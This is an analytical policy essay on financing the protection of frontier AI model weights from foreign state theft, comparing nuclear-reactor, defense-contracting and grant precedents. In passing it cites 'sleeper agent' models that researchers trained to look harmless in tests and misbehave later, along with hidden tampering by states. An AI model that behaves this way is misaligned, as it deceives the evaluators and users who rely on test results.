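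Security budgets would be hard to compare even if every company published one. An isolated data center is partly a security measure and partly a place to train models. An engineer who limits which colleagues can copy the weights may also maintain the training software. One developer could report several times as much security spending as another by counting more of its ordinary engineering as security.

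The federal government is also a customer, but so far mainly on terms that do not reimburse security costs separately. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, and it made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI the next month. OpenAI's was a fixed-amount agreement, with about $2 million committed at the start. The full $200 million, if paid in a single year, would have equaled about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion.

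Other federal sales brought in almost nothing to help pay for guards or staff vetting. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency. The companies presumably hoped to win paying customers later.

Government business can also be unreliable. In early 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A developer that builds an expensive secure facility for government work may lose the customer before recovering the cost.

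### What Congress has asked for

In Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a framework of physical and computer security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and theft, and must build on existing standards such as CMMC, the certification program for defense contractors' computers. The department can apply the requirements to its suppliers through their contracts. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026.

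The section applies to AI developers only as contractors, so a company that sells nothing to the Defense Department could ignore it, even if it had the most capable model in the world. Depending on how the department writes its contracts, a contractor might follow the requirements only for the systems it supplies. That would leave out its next model, still in training on a different cluster, even though that model could be the one a foreign state most wants.

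Congress also told the department to weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits. That makes sense for a purchasing rule, because excessive demands could drive away suppliers or delay the military's access to good software. But the department will justify much less security if it counts only the risk to its own systems than if it also counts the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

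The section refers to funding mechanisms but provides no money for developers. An authorization act sets policy and spending limits, and Congress provides the money through separate appropriations. When a contract includes a security clause, the type of contract determines who pays, not the clause itself.

Section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from capable foreign adversaries. The guidance could especially help smaller developers, because they are less able to hire former intelligence officers. This is modest in-kind support. Taxpayers pay for the NSA's research and advice, and the developer pays to act on them. If the NSA recommends an isolated network, the company still has to build it and accept slower research.

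California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. This gives the voluntary policies some legal force, but the company still chooses which attackers to prepare for. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, for example by not committing to stop foreign states.

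## Applying the precedents to AI developers

The precedents can be compared using a hypothetical AI developer that spends $20 billion a year, including $400 million (2%) on work for the federal government. It spends $200 million a year on security against criminals and would need another $1.5 billion a year to keep out foreign states. The $1.5 billion is a guess, because developers don't publish their security budgets and none has built such a defense.

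### Who would pay under each arrangement

Congress could excuse AI developers from defending against foreign governments, as the AEC excused reactor owners in 1967. The company would keep spending $200 million, taxpayers would spend nothing, and nobody would build the extra defense. Developers have so few security duties today that an exemption would change little at first. It would mainly help the company resist later demands, such as a stricter state law or a lawsuit after a theft.

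Under an unfunded mandate, the government would order the company to stop state attackers at its own expense. Its security bill would rise to $1.7 billion. If its revenue roughly covers its costs, it would have to raise prices by about 7.5% to pass on the increase. That would be fairly easy if every rival got the same order, but otherwise customers could switch to a cheaper developer.

Illinois has already passed a law of this kind. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, it requires large developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access from January 1, 2027. The cost of compliance depends on which thieves a developer has to stop. The invented company might need only the $200 million it already spends, or it might need the full $1.7 billion. A mandate also needs a serious penalty. California's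 maximum of $1 million per violation would not persuade the company to spend another $1.5 billion, but an order to switch off its models probably would.

If the company could recover security costs as defense contractors do, it would pool the whole $1.7 billion and spread it across all its work. The government would pay 2%, or $34 million, with $4 million going toward existing security and $30 million toward the extra defense. The company would still pay $1.47 billion of the extra cost. It would get the full $34 million only if all its government contracts were cost-reimbursement contracts. Under recent federal deals, AI developers would recover little or nothing this way.

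If a grant covered half the extra cost, taxpayers would pay $750 million a year, and the company would pay the other $750 million on top of the $200 million it already spends. The grant to this one company would be about three-quarters of what Congress spends each year on physical security at the nuclear weapons sites.

In-kind support is harder to price. Suppose the government vets the company's staff, warns it about foreign spies and sends official hackers to test its defenses, and these services replace $300 million of the extra spending. The company would still have to pay $1.2 billion. The services might cost taxpayers less than $300 million, because the intelligence agencies already hold much of the information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended sharing intelligence and security expertise with developers, among other low-cost measures, and thought agencies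 could carry out many of these measures with existing powers and budgets. That is plausible for warnings and advice, but teams of skilled hackers would cost much more.

Finally, the government could build a secure data center and let the company use it, much as contractors run the Energy Department's weapons sites. Taxpayers would pay the $1.5 billion for defense against states, and the company would keep paying for its ordinary security. But taxpayers would also have to buy the data center. If it cost $30 billion and lasted ten years, a long life for computer chips, that would add $3 billion a year before running costs. The government could recover some or all of this as rent, because the company would need fewer computers elsewhere.

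The table shows yearly security costs with the extra defense in place, except in the first row, where nobody builds it. The last column shows when the company would go ahead.

| Arrangement | Company pays | Taxpayers pay | When the extra defense gets built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption alone | $200 million | Nothing | Only if it is worth more than $1.5 billion a year to the owners |
| Unfunded mandate | $1.7 billion | Nothing | If the government enforces the order |
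| Recovery as an indirect cost | $1.666 billion or more | $34 million at most | Only if it is worth more than $1.47 billion to the owners |
| 50% grant for the extra cost | $950 million | $750 million | If it is worth more than $750 million to the owners |
| Support in kind | $1.4 billion | Perhaps $300 million | Only if it is worth more than $1.2 billion to the owners |
| Government-owned facility | $200 million | $1.5 billion, plus any data center costs that rent doesn't cover | If Congress provides the money and the company moves in |

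Only the mandate and the government-owned facility can get the extra defense built when the owners would gain little from it. The contractor rules would rarely change an owner's decision, because they reduce the owner's cost only from $1.5 billion to $1.47 billion.

Whether the grant works depends on how much the owners stand to gain. If keeping states out is worth $600 million a year to them, they will turn the grant down, because their half costs $750 million. If it is worth $900 million, the grant persuades them to build. If it is worth $1.6 billion, they would have built the defense anyway, and taxpayers have given them $750 million for nothing. Officials would have trouble telling these cases apart, since every applicant has a reason to claim it cannot build without the money.

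Slower research makes the grant less effective. If working in isolation costs the company $600 million a year in lost progress, its share of the burden under the grant rises from $750 million to $1.35 billion. Combining $300 million of support in kind with a grant for half of the remaining $1.2 billion would reduce the company's share of the extra spending to $600 million. A mandate may also need support in kind, especially for vetting staff.

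### How AI differs from a reactor

Sabotage leaves a reactor damaged, but copying model weights leaves the original working, so the developer may never find out. In The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had studied AI risks for the State Department, relayed an insider's account that a security official at a leading lab had dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. Harris's team was puzzled that anyone expected spies to show off what they had stolen. The account is secondhand, but the official's mistake is an easy one to make.

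An AI developer has less of its own money at stake in a theft than a reactor owner has in an act of sabotage. Sabotage may destroy the owner's expensive plant, and neighbors harmed by the radiation would know where it came from. A developer can keep selling a model after someone copies it, and people harmed by the copy may never trace the harm to the theft. Because copying can go undetected, a year without a known theft is weak evidence of good security. A government that helps pay for security would therefore have to inspect the defenses rather than pay by results.

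The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, compares the theft of model weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos. The comparison goes a little too far, because a thief still needs many chips to run the weights.

Reactors are a better comparison when the danger is an attack on a data center. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that China, which makes most of the parts needed to repair data centers, could delay supplying them after such an attack. Unlike damage to a data center, tampering with a model can stay hidden from its owner. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, mentions "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to appear harmless in tests and misbehave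 later.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, thinks developers also have less reason to prevent tampering when it is hidden. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a secret weakness planted by a foreign state for use in a future war does not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime.

The AEC wrote its 1967 rule when people feared Cuban bombers, but state hacking happens in peacetime. Lohn told a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to get American technology, along with buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. The United States is not at war with China, so a court might struggle to decide whether a Chinese hacker is an "enemy of the United States".

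Investigators can also take months to link an intrusion to a government, and sometimes they never do. A standard like the design basis threat avoids this problem by describing what attackers can do. But abilities spread quickly in computing, and Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. A technique that only a few governments have today could be available to a criminal gang in a few years, so a regulator would have to update its description often.

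Outside help is also less useful after an attack on an AI developer than after one on a reactor. Police who reach a reactor late can still prevent a release of radiation, but they cannot retrieve every copy of stolen weights once the weights are abroad. A developer can gain time by limiting outgoing data, but it has to build and pay for those limits, and they help only if someone notices the theft before the copying ends.

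Public agencies can therefore help most by finding spies before a theft. However, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. If developers left defense against foreign states to these agencies, as the AEC left defense against Cuban bombers to the Air Force, they would be relying on agencies that are already struggling.

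Security can interfere with AI research, whereas a fence around a reactor does not interfere with its operation. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes the worry that, because research depends on conversation and access, extreme security could destroy the lead it is supposed to protect. Brundage argues that this worry does not justify giving up on strong security. But it is a good reason to protect the most sensitive models first instead of isolating a whole company.

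The pace of AI development is another difficulty. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, noted in August 2025 that secure data centers take years to build while leading models advance in months. A reactor owner can spread the cost of a wall over decades, but a secure data center might need new computers soon after it opens.

### How AI differs from defense contracting

Defense contractors often sell mainly to the government, while AI developers sell mostly to private customers. The hypothetical company could recover half of its extra $1.5 billion as an indirect cost only if half of its work, or $10 billion a year, were under cost-reimbursement contracts.

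That is more than all AI-related federal contracts were worth in August 2023. Nevo cites a total of $4.6 billion, after growth of almost 1,200% in a year. If the invented company had won all of that work on cost-reimbursement terms, and the work had made up $4.6 billion of its $20 billion in yearly costs, it would have recovered 23% of its $1.7 billion security bill, or $391 million. Contract values can cover several years, so the yearly amount would probably have been smaller.

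Contractors must divide indirect costs among their contracts according to which ones benefit. Under that rule, the government would pay only in proportion to its share of an AI developer's work, even though most of the people who benefit when a foreign army fails to steal a model have no contract with the developer. Having the government pay a larger share would require a different rule.

The precedents also differ in who owns what is being protected. The security that taxpayers fund at defense contractors and weapons sites largely protects government property, such as secret designs and uranium. Reactor owners pay to protect their own plants. AI developers own their weights, so by this pattern they would pay too. But the pattern is a weak argument for who should pay, because a stolen model would be just as dangerous to the public whoever owned the original.

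### The case for public investment

Nevo argues, for much the same reasons as Mitch and colleagues, that the market will not provide enough security. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national program, led by the White House, that would give government and industry the tools to reach SL5 if they needed to.

The program includes research on subjects such as rewriting vulnerable software and building tamper-resistant hardware. The government would also help screen staff and map the supply chains for chips and software. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws and methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

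The most expensive part is a set of SL5 data centers. Federal agencies would first study whether these are feasible, then build small prototypes that could run models but not do the main part of their training. Full-scale centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

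Public money is easiest to justify for research. Suppose a tamper-resistant design would cost $600 million to develop and be worth $200 million to each of four developers. No single developer would pay for it, although together they would gain $800 million. They could share the cost, but each would have a reason to let the others pay. The government could fund the design once and let everyone use it. CSET similarly suggests that the government's defense and intelligence research agencies fund the development of secure ways for customers to use models, and publish the results openly.

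The data centers are harder to justify. Nevo presents them as an option that would not in itself slow AI development, because nobody would have to use the tools until a model became strategically important. Preparing early has value because developers could not wait to start until they discovered that a model was dangerous. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. But a secure data center protects only what is inside it, so if a developer trains a model elsewhere and moves it in months later, a state may already have a copy. The prototypes would have this weakness by design, since they could not be used for the main training.

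The centers might also be too small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, a program costing tens of billions of dollars could hold only a fraction of the industry's most valuable work. Belfield also explores a larger alternative, a partnership in which companies, the United States and its allies would train the most capable models together at heavily protected sites. That could spread the cost among several governments, but they would have to agree on who controls the models.

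### Federal responsibility and Neuberger's case for a duty

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (*Just Security*, November 30, 2026) that Washington must treat the security of leading AI labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The main strength of their position is that a theft could harm the whole country, so a company's board should not decide alone how much risk everyone takes.

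As with the 1967 rule, however, federal responsibility does not determine who pays. Someone who agrees with Feldman and colleagues could support a mandate, a grant or a government-owned data center. Acting alone, the president can more easily provide support in kind than money, because agencies can share staff and information within their existing budgets, whereas Congress would normally have to fund a new $750 million grant.

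President Trump moved in this direction in June 2026, when he directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). How much this helps will depend on the people and money the agencies assign to it.

The Cipher Brief article argues that AI companies cannot counter foreign states alone and proposes that one federal agency coordinate help for them. That agency would offer security services designed for AI developers, as the Energy Department does for electricity companies. The article also recommends that officials learn more about unreleased models, so that foreign hackers do not know more about them than the US government does. A lead agency would make help easier to find, but developers would still have to build most of the defense themselves.

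Anne Neuberger wants the government to require more of developers, which would put more of the burden on the companies. The hypothetical company could afford to comply, since keeping its model away from foreign states would cost $1.5 billion a year, only 7.5% of its yearly costs. There is also a good economic argument for her view. This protection is part of the cost of supplying the model, so the customers who benefit should pay for it in the price. A subsidy would keep the price below the full cost of supplying the model.

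Neuberger has also argued that AI differs fundamentally from the nuclear case because private companies are developing it. The point is fair for nuclear weapons but weaker for reactors, which private companies have owned for decades under strict federal rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends treating AI much like nuclear materials. The government would define levels of hazard and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. Developers would presumably pay for the safeguards, as reactor owners do.

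Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has warned against too much regulation and called for closer collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). His warning has some merit, because a US mandate could make every American developer spend more on security while Chinese rivals could spend less. But weak security also helps those rivals if it lets their government steal American models. Whether a mandate would put US companies at a disadvantage therefore depends on both how much it cost them and how much theft it prevented.

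### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of getting developers to improve security, drawing on seven existing US security regimes, interviews with experts and earlier research. Their ratings are informed judgments about programs that do not yet exist for AI.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
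| Government authorization for AI that federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings cover how heavy the burden would be but not who would ultimately pay. In principle, a grant could accompany any of the four models. Without a grant, the first model would resemble the unfunded mandate in the worked example. It would require a new law and could include inspections, penalties and an order to suspend operations. Government hackers would also test developers' defenses, which would give the companies some in-kind support.

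Like the security requirements Congress ordered for the Defense Department's AI suppliers, the second model would apply only to developers that want federal business. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict requirements could drive developers away. For example, the invented company would lose money by spending $1.5 billion to keep its government work, even if that work made $200 million a year in profit. It would do better to give up the contracts, or to build a small secure system for the government and leave its other models unchanged.

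Industry certification has a similar problem. A certificate would improve a developer's reputation, but that benefit would probably be worth less than $1.5 billion, so members would have a reason to agree on easier standards. But Mitch and colleagues think companies might follow standards more willingly if they helped write them. They expect the fourth model, voluntary cooperation, to strengthen security only in particular areas and mainly at the firms that take part.

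Mitch and colleagues think that strict government standards may be justified if AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the risk is smaller. Policymakers therefore have to judge how dangerous a stolen model would be before deciding how much burden to accept.

### Objections to public payment

The obvious objection to a grant is that it subsidizes rich companies. Taxpayers would give the hypothetical developer $750 million a year to protect its own property, and its shareholders would keep the profits. The best reply is that taxpayers would also be protecting themselves, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on them. This argument justifies paying only for defenses the company would not otherwise build. The government could also ask for the money back if the company later became very profitable.

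Public money could also lead companies to spend less of their own on security. Suppose the government pays half of all spending on defense against states. A company could relabel $100 million of its existing security as defense against states and collect $50 million without adding any protection. It might also delay a project it was about to pay for, hoping for a grant. The government could reduce the problem by having auditors record what the company spent before the program began and paying only for increases. But auditors would still have trouble dividing the time of engineers who do both security and ordinary work, and a company that invested in security early would get less than one that waited.

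Some developers would worry more about the conditions attached to the money. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has noted that national security agencies tend toward secrecy and central control and struggle to adapt to commercial technology. An agency that paid for the defenses might want a say in whom the company hires, what it publishes and who can use its models, and foreign researchers could lose access to their own projects.

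The government can restrict a developer's models without contributing to its security budget, so refusing the money would not prevent government intervention. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*.

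The government may also have stronger powers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defense contracts and to direct the supply of computing power. This could come close to nationalization, although experts dispute whether the law could support it in practice. A compulsory contract would at least pay the company for its work, and if the contract reimbursed costs, the company could also recover a larger share of its security spending.

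Expensive security rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Many of the costs are fixed, since even a small developer needs an isolated network and people to watch it. Suppose a rival with $2 billion of yearly costs needed $800 million for defense against states. That would be 40% of its costs, compared with 7.5% for the invented company. A 50% grant would cut the smaller developer's share to 20%, still a serious handicap.

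Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* discusses a similar criticism in the separate debate over models whose weights anyone can download. Critics accuse Anthropic of using national security to justify costs that only large labs can afford. A government could answer the criticism by applying strict rules only to developers of the most dangerous models. Small companies would avoid the costs at first, but they would have to pay them in full just as they were becoming serious competitors. A government-owned data center could help them more by renting out secure space, as long as the large developers had not already taken it all.
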